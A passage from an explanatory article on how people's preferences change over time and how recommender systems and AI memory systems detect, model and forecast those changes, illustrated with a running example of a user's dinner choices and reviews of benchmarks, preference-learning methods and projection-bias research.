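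The other rows of the table suggest that uniform noise is not the full explanation. If everyone's ratings had the same bell-shaped error, large enough to produce 17.5% at three points, about 70% of events would qualify at two points and fewer than 2% at four, by a rough calculation that ignores the ends of the scale. The actual figures are 45.7% and 6.6%. Large moves were therefore concentrated in a minority of cases. Some of those people's preferences may really have changed, but careless raters would produce the same pattern.

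The released data allow a better test. Participants also rated six preferences for events that they later delayed or cancelled, and Li and colleagues left these out of the estimate. If these ratings changed almost as often even though the event had not happened, most of the 17.5% would be noise. The comparison would be imperfect, because looking forward to an event or cancelling it can also affect what people want. Participants rated the event-related preferences again in later surveys, so researchers can also check whether a new rating lasted or had returned to its old level a month later. The published estimate uses only the two-week comparison, which cannot separate a lasting change from the excitement of a recent experience.

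The sample is also narrow. About 87% of participants worked in data annotation or AI training, nearly all were under 40, and 80% were single. People who rate things for a living may use a seven-point scale more consistently than others, or may hurry through it. Their events were new experiences they had planned, so the estimate is weak evidence about the effects of bereavement, illness or losing a job. Participants also chose the six preferences as ones the event might affect, so the rate is probably higher than it would be for six picked at random.

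### Looking for change in ordinary behaviour

Commercial systems rarely ask the same question twice, so they have to look for change in clicks and purchases, where the options also differ from one day to the next. One common approach is to require repetition. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) built user profiles for a benchmark from more than a million social-media interactions, treating an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated pattern as a possible change. An explicit action such as a like adds one point to a candidate preference, and an implicit one such as a long view adds half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, while a short-term intention, such as interest in a coming trip, needs 3.

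Such a rule would stop the assistant from rewriting Ana's profile after one light dinner, but it would also make the assistant slow to notice a real change. Jiang and colleagues chose the thresholds by trial on their own data, which cover only 30 days per user, so an enthusiasm that lasts a month could pass as a long-term preference.

Other researchers calculate a score for how much each user's preferences drift. *MEMOIR* (2026) divides a user's history into successive periods and combines how much the mix of product categories changes between neighbouring periods, how much the average rating varies, and how many of the items are new to the user. Such a score can be misleading without a baseline for noise. Even if Ana's taste stayed the same, the share of hearty dinners would differ by about 14 percentage points on average between two sets of ten dinners. *MEMOIR* labels the quarter of users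 with the highest scores "high drift", so that group would be just as large if nobody's preferences had changed.

Engineers can apply the repeated-question test to behavioural data by checking whether differences grow with the time between measurements. *ELBO_TDS* (2025) describes such a check on data from a large working recommender. Quantities such as click-through rates varied noticeably from day to day but changed little over longer periods. Ana's answers show the same pattern when her mood varies but her taste stays the same. The result covers only a limited period and the features that the recommender uses, so individual users' preferences could still be changing more slowly.

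Recommender researchers have also put time into the preference model itself. An early example is Yehuda Koren's work on Netflix film ratings, *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009), which modelled the drift of preferences from dated behaviour. A simple time-aware model of Ana could set the difference between her two scores $t$ months after the start at

$$1.4 - 0.3t + \text{a deviation for that evening}$$

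The middle term accounts for Ana's change from +1.4 to −0.4 over six months, and the last accounts for her moods. How well the model separates the change from the moods depends on how freely engineers let each term vary. If the evening term can take any value, it will fit every chance variation in the log. But a straight line would blur a sudden change, such as the one in the week Ana took up running.

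### How accuracy falls as the evidence ages

A model's accuracy can drop both because the model is outdated and because the user has become harder to predict, so the drop doesn't directly measure how outdated the model is. The always-hearty rule falls from 80% accuracy at month 0 to 40% at month 6, but a fresh model, which would always predict light, would be right only 60% of the time at month 6. The outdated model therefore accounts for 20 of the 40 lost percentage points, and the other 20 are lost because Ana is now harder for any model to predict.

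| Ana's probability of choosing hearty at month 6 | Old model | Fresh model | Total drop from 80% | Loss from being outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | 60% | 20 points | 0 points |
| 0.40 | 40% | 60% | 40 points | 20 points |
| 0.05 | 5% | 95% | 75 points | 90 points |

In the top row, Ana's preference has changed but hearty is still her favourite, so retraining would not make this kind of model more accurate. In the bottom row, her preference has become so strong that retraining would raise accuracy by more than the total drop.

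The kidney study allows a rough version of this comparison. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's answers from one session and tested it on every later session. For the 153 people who were unstable on both measures, error rose with the number of questions since training in three of the four cases, all except models trained on the second session. If their regression uses the natural logarithm, models trained on the first session were wrong about 31% of the time midway through the fifth session, compared with 27% for models trained on the fourth. For the 147 people who were stable on both measures, the figures are about 17% and 14%.

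A model that was about six days older was therefore roughly three percentage points less accurate in both groups. The difference between the groups was much larger, about 13 points even with the fresher models, so in this study a person's consistency affected accuracy far more than the model's age did. The estimate is approximate because the regressions for different sessions cover partly different people.

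In *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025) argue that the usual test on held-back data measures a recommender's performance at only one moment. They propose retraining a model repeatedly and measuring how well it retains old patterns and how quickly it adapts to new ones. A recommender needs both abilities if an old preference may return, as Ana's could after an injury.

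In *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), researchers at Spotify studied a much longer period. They used a decade of music and podcast listening by about 10,000 users to test how well a model predicted what someone would play next. Without retraining, the model lost accuracy, and it lost more over six months than over one.

Changing tastes are only one possible cause of the decline. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* also lists seasons, listening situations such as commuting, and new releases. A model has no listening data on songs released after it was trained, even if its users' tastes stay the same.

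The Spotify team also compared the untouched model with one it kept retraining on all the new data, which is the comparison needed in Ana's example. Retraining on a random fifth of the new data closed 38% of the gap between the two models after one year, so some of the untouched model's error came from being out of date. But a retrained model learns about new songs as well as changes in listeners, and the size of the gap does not show how much is due to each.

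*SCaLRec* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to separating changed preferences from new options, using data from Foursquare, an app where people record the places they visit. The researchers kept the list of candidate places fixed and replaced only a stored numerical summary with an older version. Accuracy still fell steadily as the summary got older, and it fell faster when the candidate list was old too. New options therefore cannot explain the whole decline. The rest may not come from changed preferences either, because where people go next depends on where they have just been, which an old summary doesn't include.

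## Updating the model after the user has changed

By month 6, the assistant has logged many dinners that suggest Ana likes hearty food and only a few that suggest she likes light food. If it counts them all equally, the old dinners will outweigh the new ones for months. It can correct this by giving old dinners less weight. It can also ask Ana whether her taste has changed, or infer that it may have from something she mentions, such as her evening runs.

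### Giving old evidence less weight

Suppose the assistant has logged 100 of Ana's dinners around month 0, of which 80 were hearty, and 20 around month 6, of which 8 were hearty. If every dinner counts equally, the assistant estimates the probability that she will choose hearty as 88/120, or 0.73, and keeps ranking it first. If a dinner's weight instead halves every month, a month-0 dinner counts 1/64 as much as a new one by month 6. The 100 old dinners then count as about 1.6 dinners, and the estimate falls to 0.43, close to the true 0.40.

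Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply this idea to language models trained on preferences that people expressed over a long period. Their method extends direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers without first fitting a separate reward model. The language model serves as its own scoring function. Leaving out a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, an answer's score is

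$$\tau \log \frac{\text{probability that the model in training gives this answer}}{\text{probability that the original model gives it}}$$

An answer therefore scores highly if training has made it more likely. The constant $\tau$ sets the scale.

For each comparison $i$, let $h_i$ be the score of the answer the person preferred minus the score of the one they rejected. The Bradley-Terry formula turns $h_i$ into a probability. Training then reduces the negative logarithm of that probability, a penalty that is large when the person's choice surprises the model. Son and colleagues multiply each penalty by a discount before adding them up:

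$$\text{loss} = \sum_i \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1} \left[-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-h_i}}\right]$$

Here $T$ is the present, $t_i$ is the time of the comparison, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest comparisons have a weight of 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the weight halves about every 14 time steps, and a comparison 50 steps older than the newest counts for about 8% as much. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary direct preference optimisation. The discount reduces how strongly an old choice affects the model but leaves the direction of its effect the same.

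Son and colleagues also prove a limit on the method's expected *regret*, the average reward it loses compared with the best model for today's preferences. The limit rises with the square root of the total drift and falls with the fourth root of the number of comparisons. Halving it therefore takes 16 times as much data if the total drift stays the same, whereas standard guarantees for fixed preferences need only four times as much. The proof covers a simple class of models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, and it requires data from every period. It also assumes that developers know an upper limit on the total drift, which they need to choose $\gamma$ but would have to guess in practice.

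If the assistant wrongly assumes that the user has changed, it makes more ranking errors because it discounts evidence that is still good. Suppose Ana had picked hearty with probability 0.60 all along. With 120 equally weighted dinners, the assistant would wrongly rank light first about 1% of the time. If the weights halved every month, it would do so about 13% of the time, because it would rely almost entirely on the last 20 dinners.

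This drawback did not show up when Son and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 2 7B, on 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 time steps. When preferences stayed fixed, the discounted method matched the ordinary one. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the discounted data carry about as much information as 3,900 equally weighted comparisons, by the usual formula for weighted samples, and that may still have been plenty. Discounting is more likely to hurt an assistant that has only a hundred observations of one user.

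When preferences did change, discounting helped by up to about 20 percentage points, most when the change was large and recent. But the drift was artificial. In some tests, the researchers switched from one automatic judge to another partway through the data. In others, they gradually moved survey opinions from those of the United States towards those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted method scored above 60% in these survey tests, while ordinary methods scored about 55%. Adding the date to each prompt so that the model could learn the trend made little difference. In one set of tests, the researchers calculated the discount from the date of the change, which developers would not normally know.

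A single discount also makes all of a user's preferences fade from the model at the same rate. Ana's avoidance of a food she is allergic to would fade as quickly as a craving for soup. And the method updates the model only when she makes new choices, so nothing changes when Ana says she has taken up running.

### Inferring a change from an event

Li and colleagues built HorizonBench to measure how well language models make this kind of inference. Real conversations rarely show exactly when or why a preference changed, so they used simulated ones. A program sets a simulated user's preferences and when they change, and a language model then writes six months of conversations to match.

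For each change, the program selects a few related preferences, and a language model invents a life event that could plausibly change them all and generates their new values. A short conversation mentions the event but not the new preferences. Some histories also contain later conversations that reveal a new preference, so the event is not always the only clue.

One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in a historic building in Philadelphia. After a break-up in September, she finds stories comforting. Over the next two months, the restaurant has a fire and she wins a national heritage award, among other events, and the program's record now lists her as preferring step-by-step plans. In December, the night before a radio debate about rezoning, she asks the assistant to boost her confidence. The model under test must choose from five replies. The correct one gives her three steps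 for the next day. Another fits her old preference by telling an inspiring story about her walk to City Hall. The other three offer reflective questions, quick tips or sympathy.

Li and colleagues filtered the questions for difficulty. They gave each one to five language models without the full history and kept it only if all five got it wrong. Of 45,006 candidates, 4,245 remained, and 59% of those concern changed preferences.

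The best of the 25 models in the main test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% that guessing would give. The models were 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. When the old preference was among the four wrong answers, the models chose it in 29.2% of their errors, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly.

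### How much of the error comes from outdated preferences

These effects are statistically clear but small. The average model got 72% of the questions about unchanged preferences wrong, so most of the errors have some other cause. The excess of outdated answers comes mainly from questions written by OpenAI's o3, where 38.2% of errors were the old preference. On questions written by the other two models, which make up more than three quarters of the total, the figures were 25.7% and 24.6%, about what an even spread of errors across the wrong options would give.

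The 25% figure is a rough baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. A better baseline would be how often the same model picks the old preference without seeing the history. Any difference between that rate and the rate with the history would then come from what the user had said.

The filter also makes the low scores hard to interpret. It removes questions whose correct answer looks natural to a model that doesn't know the user. The remaining correct answers therefore tend to look less natural than the wrong ones, so models can score below chance. When Li and colleagues kept every question that at least three of the five models got wrong, average accuracy rose to 38.9%, but the gap between changed and unchanged preferences stayed about the same, at 2.5 points.

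The gap also isn't simply due to models forgetting over long conversations. It widened to 5.7 points in a version that tested preferences within two weeks of the user last expressing them, although only 233 of those questions concerned changed preferences.

Some of the answers the benchmark counts as correct are debatable. For example, a fire and an award might not make a real person prefer plans to stories. Li and colleagues checked a sample of 60 questions by showing three annotators the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the event, then asking them to choose the new preference from five options. The majority chose the designated answer on 86.7% of the questions, and all three chose it on 42 of them (70%). The designated answers are therefore mostly reasonable, but perhaps one in seven is not the one people would pick. On those 42 questions, the 25 models were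 right 29.9% of the time, only slightly more often than usual, so disputed answers don't explain most of their errors.

A separate test of 200 questions gives stronger evidence. Li and colleagues gave two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, only the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one about the event, and any that later expressed the new preference. This cut the typical input from 117,000 tokens (word fragments) to 5,300. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user states the change.

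| What the model read | Astra: correct | Astra: chose old preference | Argon: correct | Argon: chose old preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| The same, with the change stated | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help either model, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Stating the change raised accuracy by 22 points for Astra and 11 for Argon. When given only the relevant conversations, each model made more than half of its errors by following the old preference, a much larger share than in the main test.

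The result is more convincing for Astra than for Argon. As a control, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox in the same place. Astra's accuracy barely changed, but Argon's rose by 4.6 points, nearly half its gain from the statement of the change. Argon may also have had little room to improve. When the two models read single replies and named the preference each reply reflected, they matched the program's record about 82% of the time. If that error and the annotators' 13% disagreement are independent, a good reader might agree with the benchmark only about 71% of the time, and Argon reached 69%.

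After the user stated the change, each model still picked the old preference in about half of its remaining errors. Failure to infer the change can't explain those errors. The models may have given too much weight to the conversations that expressed the old preference.

Claude Opus 4.5 was less accurate on changed preferences when Li and colleagues gave it ten passages chosen by a search program instead of the full history. Its accuracy fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 42%. Keyword search found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of questions, no better than a random draw of the same size (22.1%). Keyword search works poorly when a question shares few words with the relevant conversation, as with a question about how to comfort someone and a conversation about a fire. The model also received only ten of more than four thousand passages, so a larger selection might have done better.

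Written memories did no better. Mem0, a commercial system that extracts memories as conversations arrive, scored 19.9% with GPT-4.1 answering, compared with 19.3% for GPT-4.1 with the full history. Both scores are close to guessing, so the comparison is weak evidence. In a more informative test, the newer models, Astra and Argon, read the relevant conversations and wrote notes, with instructions to record any preference that had changed and why. Astra scored 21.5% when answering from the notes, 5.5 points lower than when answering from the conversations themselves. Argon scored 42.0%, a drop of 16 points.

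### Other tests of outdated memories

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models detect outdated facts about a user as well as outdated preferences. In one example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. The researchers asked about each of 400 such changes in three ways. For the broken leg, they might ask directly whether the user still cycles to work, request a maintenance plan for the bike the user "rides every day", or ask for help with this week's commute without mentioning the bike or the leg.

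Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the nine language models they tested, with an overall score of 55.2%.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy | New information about the same fact, such as a lease in another city | New information about a related fact, such as a broken leg |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Given a request that assumes it does | 30% | 14% |
| Asked for help that depends on it | 71% | 55% |

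The model could usually identify an outdated memory when someone asked about it, but it often followed requests that assumed the old fact was still true. Ana might ask for "my usual Friday stew" out of habit, and an assistant with a record of her running could still check whether she wants it.

Chao and colleagues also traced failures inside a memory system called LightMem. For the first two kinds of question, its search found the new information 77.5% of the time, but it still gave wrong answers to 56% of those direct questions and 99% of the requests that assumed the old fact. When new information arrived, LightMem often retrieved the old memory that it contradicted, but marked only 3.3% of those memories for updating, so the outdated memory usually stayed in storage with its replacement. In HorizonBench, by contrast, the search seldom found the relevant event. A memory system can therefore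 fail either to find new information or to use it correctly.

The researchers' own prototype, CUPMEM, deals with conflicts when new information arrives. It searches for memories that the information might affect, including ones on related subjects, and then keeps each one, replaces it, marks it as outdated or marks the matter as unresolved. This raised the score of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and false assumptions. When users simply asked for help, CUPMEM scored 32% and 43% on the two kinds of change, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

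Results for written memory were more favourable on PersonaMem-v3, a benchmark that Jiang and colleagues built from social-media activity. In one of its tasks, the model answers a question after a preference has changed or a short-term interest has expired. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% with the full history, 79.7% with a written memory that it kept revising, and 56.9% with Mem0. Changes in this benchmark show up as repeated patterns of behaviour, which a summary can capture more easily than the implications of a single event. That may be why written memory improved accuracy here but reduced it in HorizonBench.

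The same written memory did worse on a related task, ranking posts before and after a short-term interest, such as a planned trip, ended. GPT-5.5 scored 56.4 with the full history but 46.2 with the memory, and a smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 51.3 with the full history but 44.9 with the memory. A summary may record that Ana is interested in Lisbon but omit the date of her flight home.

To protect privacy, the benchmark's underlying data set pools the activity of about ten people with similar interests and draws each artificial user from the pool. A shift in such a user's behaviour could therefore reflect a difference between two people rather than a change in one person's preferences.

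### Asking before acting and learning from corrections

A user whose preferences have changed could tell the agent so in one sentence. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, PAHF, that learns from its user both before and after it acts. Before acting, it searches its notes about the user and asks a question if the request is still ambiguous. After acting, it accepts corrections and revises the notes.

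The researchers tested it on two sets of tasks. In one, a simulated household robot fetched objects or put them away for 40 users. In the other, an agent chose products for 20 shoppers. The users were also simulated, mostly by language models given a written description of the user's preferences. Each agent learned a user's preferences and took a test without feedback. The preferences then changed, and the agent had a chance to learn again before taking a second test.

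| Success rate | Robot, original preferences | Robot, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Accepts corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

The robot that only asked questions did worse after users' preferences changed than one with no memory. Once it had a note about someone's favourite drink, it no longer treated the request as ambiguous and stopped asking. An assistant confident that Ana likes hearty food would fail in the same way. The agents that accepted corrections recovered, because a user can correct an agent even when it isn't uncertain.

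In the robot tasks, PAHF scored 70.5% before the preferences changed and recovered to 68.8% afterward. Some of this apparent recovery probably came from the new preferences being easier to guess, because the robot without a memory improved from 32.3% to 44.8%, and PAHF's lead over it shrank from 38 points to 24. In the shopping tasks, PAHF did far better after the change than before it, although the agent without a memory did not improve. Extra practice may account for some of PAHF's gain, so the gain may not reflect recovery alone.

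Liang and colleagues support the design with a proof. If preferences change but requests are otherwise unambiguous, an agent that updates after its first mistake makes at most about one mistake per change, while an agent that never learns from corrections keeps making mistakes for as long as it is used. The proof assumes that each correction reveals the right action and that one update is enough to fix the agent's model.

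Real users are less helpful than the simulated shoppers, who told the agent exactly which feature of a product was wrong. Ana, for example, might eat the stew and say nothing. The success rates also don't count the time users spend answering questions, so we can't tell from them how often an agent should ask.

### Overwriting a lasting preference

An assistant that updates after its first mistake can also update too readily. If it always predicts that Ana will repeat her last choice, it will be right 68% of the time at month 0, 12 points below the 80% it would get by always predicting hearty. After her taste has changed, predicting her last choice will be right 52% of the time, 12 points above the old model's 40%.

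Waiting for several light dinners in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response to a real change. The average waits below assume that Ana's choices on different nights are independent.

| Light dinners in a row before the assistant switches | Wait for a false alarm, at month-0 tastes | Wait to notice the change, at month-6 tastes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 dinners | 1.7 dinners |
| 2 | 30 dinners | 4.4 dinners |
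| 3 | 155 dinners | 9 dinners |
| 4 | 780 dinners | 17 dinners |

A visit from Ana's parents could produce seven light dinners in a row without any change in her own taste, so an assistant that requires only three in a row could mistake the visit for a lasting change. To tell them apart, it needs to know the reason for the light dinners, not just how many there were.

Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a user called Kate, whose favourite drink is Coke. When she says she is sleepy, the robot brings her a Coke, and she tells it that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. The robot should add this exception and keep the general rule. When she later switches from tea to coffee when sleepy, the robot should replace the exception but still leave Coke as her favourite. The robot can tell what to update because Kate states the condition each time. If she had only said "I'd rather have tea", it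 could not have known whether she meant only that day, whenever she was sleepy, or every day from then on.

PAHF's way of storing notes could lose information about the user. When a new note closely resembles an old one, a language model merges the two and the result replaces the old text. If the model merges "favourite drink is Coke" and "prefers tea when sleepy" badly, the new note could leave out that Coke is the favourite or that the preference for tea applies when the user is sleepy.

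STALE and HorizonBench differ in how much they penalise a system for being too quick to treat memories as outdated. All 400 STALE scenarios contain a real change, so such a system loses no marks for this error. In one example, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by the dry heat. The system is meant to infer that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they could be on holiday. HorizonBench includes unchanged preferences, so a model that assumed every event had changed them would lose marks on those questions. But 59% of its questions concern changed preferences, so tuning an assistant to do well on HorizonBench could make it expect change too often.

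Keeping old preferences limits the damage from either error. CUPMEM marks outdated memories as history instead of deleting them. The user with the broken leg will probably want to cycle again, and an assistant that had erased the habit would have to relearn it. For the same reason, Ana's profile should tie her taste for light food to her evening runs.

The assistant can also ask the user about a surprising choice. One light dinner is too little evidence to rewrite Ana's profile, but it gives the assistant a reason to ask whether she wants light food just for tonight or from now on. Her answer about tonight is likely to be reliable, but she may be wrong about what she will want in the coming months.

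## Predicting preferences the user does not yet have

Some decisions, such as buying a prepaid meal plan or a non-refundable holiday, commit Ana months ahead. For these decisions, the assistant has to predict what she will want or rely on her own prediction.

### Three kinds of forecast

A *no-change forecast* assumes Ana's tastes will stay the same. A *trend forecast* assumes they will keep changing in the same direction at the same rate. An *event forecast* predicts what she will want if a particular thing happens, such as an injury that ends her running.

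Suppose the assistant estimated her score for hearty food minus her score for light food at +1.4 in month 0, +0.5 in month 3 and −0.4 in month 6, and now needs a forecast for month 12. If she keeps running, the difference will level off at −0.8. The no-change forecast of −0.4 would then overestimate her preference for hearty food, while the trend forecast, which subtracts another 0.3 a month to reach −2.2, would underestimate it. The trend forecast implies that she will pick hearty food one night in ten, when she will actually pick it about three nights in ten.

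| Forecast made in month 6 | Predicted difference in month 12 | Error if she keeps running (actual −0.8) | Error if an injury stops her (actual +1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −0.4 | 0.4 too hearty | 1.4 too light |
| Trend | −2.2 | 1.4 too light | 3.2 too light |
| Event | −0.4 if running, +1.4 if not | 0.4 too hearty | 0.4 too hearty |

The event forecast comes from the earlier formula that ties Ana's taste to her running. While she keeps running, it does no better than the no-change forecast. It helps only if the injury happens and the assistant already knows that running affects what she likes to eat. To order in advance, the assistant also needs to know how likely the injury is. If the chance is 10%, the probability that she will want hearty food is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.44, so light food is still the better order.

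Trend forecasts are also sensitive to noise. If the three measurements have independent errors of the same typical size, a straight line fitted to them gives a month 12 forecast with about 2.2 times that error, while the no-change forecast has only the error of the last measurement. Extrapolating a trend is therefore worthwhile only if the trend is strong and lasting.

### Projection bias

Ana may know things about her future that the assistant doesn't, such as a plan to train for a marathon. But people's forecasts of their own tastes have a characteristic error. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far they will go. The simplest version of their model is

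$$\text{predicted future utility} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{true future utility} + \alpha \times \text{present utility}$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0$ the person predicts perfectly, and at $\alpha = 1$ they expect to feel exactly as they do now.

For Ana, whose difference goes from +1.4 to −0.4, the month-0 prediction of the later difference is

$$-0.4(1-\alpha) + 1.4\alpha = 1.8\alpha - 0.4$$

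This is positive when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.4/1.8, or about 0.22, in which case she chooses the wrong dish for month 6. The threshold is low because her new preference will be weak compared with the size of the change. If the later difference were −1.4 instead, she would choose correctly for any $\alpha$ below 0.5.

An experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which Loewenstein and colleagues describe, gives a rough idea of how large $\alpha$ can be. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, either right after lunch or late in the afternoon. The table shows the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, over fruit.

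| | Will be hungry on delivery | Will be full on delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Workers who expected to be hungry chose more unhealthy snacks, so they anticipated part of the change. But their hunger when choosing also affected their choice, even though it would have passed by the time the snack came. Suppose the choices of workers who were in the same state both times reflect true tastes, 78% when hungry and 26% when full. Converting all four percentages into score differences with the Bradley-Terry formula then gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.31 for workers who were hungry when choosing and 0.44 for those who were full. Either value would lead Ana to choose the wrong dish.

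People made this error even about something as familiar as hunger, which matters more than the exact values. In another experiment, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted $6.37 for it on average, while people without one would pay only $1.85. Even though the experimenters rewarded accurate guesses about the other group, owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both groups' guesses were a little over halfway from their own valuation to the other group's actual one, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.45. This experiment tested predictions about other people, but a separate study found a similar error when people predicted what they would charge for a mug once they owned it.

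Loewenstein and colleagues mention one possible exception to their rule. People seem to expect to get used to unwanted noise, such as traffic, but tend to find it more and more irritating. In that case they mispredict the direction of the change, and the formula does not hold for any value of $\alpha$.

### Models that learn from plans

A model trained on users' plans reproduces their projection bias. A meal service might ask users like Ana every month to choose their dinners for six months later, then fit a scoring function to those choices. With $\alpha = 0.4$, Ana plans as if the later difference will be +0.32, and the model learns that number. It will do well when tested on held-back plans, because they contain the same error. More plans would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

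The service could detect the error by comparing plans with what users actually want six months later (unless six months of hearty dinners have kept their tastes where the plans put them). If it knew $\alpha$, it could also correct each plan:

$$\text{true future difference} = \frac{\text{planned difference} - \alpha \times \text{present difference}}{1-\alpha}$$

For Ana, this gives (0.32 − 0.4 × 1.4)/0.6 = −0.4, the right answer. But if the service used 0.2 for $\alpha$, the corrected value would be +0.05 and the service would still send the wrong dish. Dividing by $1-\alpha$ also magnifies any noise in the plans. One value of $\alpha$ may not suit all of a user's choices. Loewenstein and colleagues note that their simple version is too restrictive as a general definition because it treats someone as equally bad at predicting how they will feel when thirsty and when addicted to cocaine.

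Loewenstein and colleagues show that people who can buy something on any day, but can't easily return it, tend to buy too much. They buy on a day when they want it unusually strongly and assume they will keep wanting it that much. If an assistant let Ana start a year's subscription on any evening but made it hard to cancel, its record of her preferences would mostly reflect the evenings when she most wanted stew.

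### Catalogue orders in cold weather

Buyers make similar errors with their own money. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied catalogue orders for cold-weather items. Someone who orders a coat on a freezing day may overestimate how much they will want it later, which would make them more likely to return it. The researchers estimate that the probability of a return is 3.95% higher when the temperature on the day of the order is 30°F (about 17°C) lower.

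That is a small effect for a large difference in temperature. One reason may be that most people who order a winter coat would have wanted it in any weather, so the temperature affects only customers who are nearly indifferent about buying one. Returns also undercount mistakes, because people often keep things they regret buying.

The result shows that the weather on the day had too much influence, but not why. Buchheim and Kolaska, who study how the weather affects advance bookings for an outdoor cinema, list other explanations for this kind of behaviour. Buyers may expect the current weather to last, which is an error about the weather and not about their tastes. Or a cold day may draw their attention to the advantages of a coat. An assistant could correct the first error with a weather forecast and reduce the second effect by asking again on a mild day. Neither step would help a customer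 who knows that April will be warm but cannot imagine how little they will then want a coat.

### The end-of-history illusion

Hunger and weather change within hours or weeks, but Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked about changes over decades. They recruited most of their participants, over 80% of them women, through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In the study most relevant here, 7,130 adults aged 18 to 68 named their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and their best friend. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to report whether each answer had been the same ten years earlier, and the rest to predict whether it would be the same ten years later.

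They then compared predictions and memories of the same stage of life, such as what 30-year-olds expected for the next ten years and what 40-year-olds remembered of the last ten. People expected fewer changes than those a decade older remembered, even among the oldest participants. Similar studies of personality and values gave the same result. The researchers called this the end-of-history illusion, because people seem to believe they have only now become the person they will remain.

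A smaller study of 170 people looked at what this might cost. Some named their current favourite band and said how much they would pay today to see it in ten years, which averaged $129. Others named their favourite band from ten years earlier and said how much they would pay to see it in the coming week, which averaged $80.

### What the comparison can and cannot establish

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, points out that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Someone who thinks they are as likely to become more outgoing as more shy will do best to predict no change. The same problem affects predictions about favourites. Suppose each of a person's five favourites has a 40% chance of changing over ten years. The best guess about each is that it will stay the same, so even people who knew these odds and were under no illusion would predict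 no changes, while people looking back on the same decade would report two on average.

Quoidbach and colleagues' supplementary analysis suggests that this accounts for part of the result. Participants answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which let them express some doubt, but the researchers reduced the answers to "same" or "different" for the main analysis. The coefficient for the gap between predictions and memories was 0.19 with the simplified answers and 0.06 with the original ones. If both are standardised, as the paper's notation suggests, most of the gap disappears when the answers include how sure people were. The researchers also asked 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". People could answer that question without naming a direction, and they still predicted less change than others remembered.

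To check whether people remember change in their personalities accurately, Quoidbach and colleagues used a separate survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 American adults twice, about ten years apart. They calculated intraclass correlations, which equal 1 when two sets of ratings match exactly. The correlation was 0.52 for actual change over ten years, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. They concluded that people remember change fairly accurately but predict too little of it.

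The two surveys used different personality questionnaires, and noise affects their comparisons by different amounts. The Americans gave their two ratings in separate sittings, so passing moods made the ratings agree less. The other participants rated themselves now and at another date in a single sitting, when the same mood could affect both answers. If such moods account for 13% of the variation in ratings, the predicted figure of 0.65 would fall to 0.52 with separate sittings, which matches the real figure. That share is realistic, since the two-week personality retest in Park and colleagues' study had a correlation of 0.86 across people, which leaves 14% for noise. The same adjustment would lower the remembered figure to 0.38, which would mean that people had exaggerated how much they had changed.

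Studies that follow the same people give more direct evidence about memory. *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* reports on people whose partner preferences were measured 13 years apart. They had come to place more importance on a partner's status and resources, but believed they placed less. Urminsky and co-authors compared predicted, actual and remembered change in personality, values and performance. On average, people underestimated both how much they would change and how much they had changed. When predicting, they were especially likely to overlook changes for the worse.

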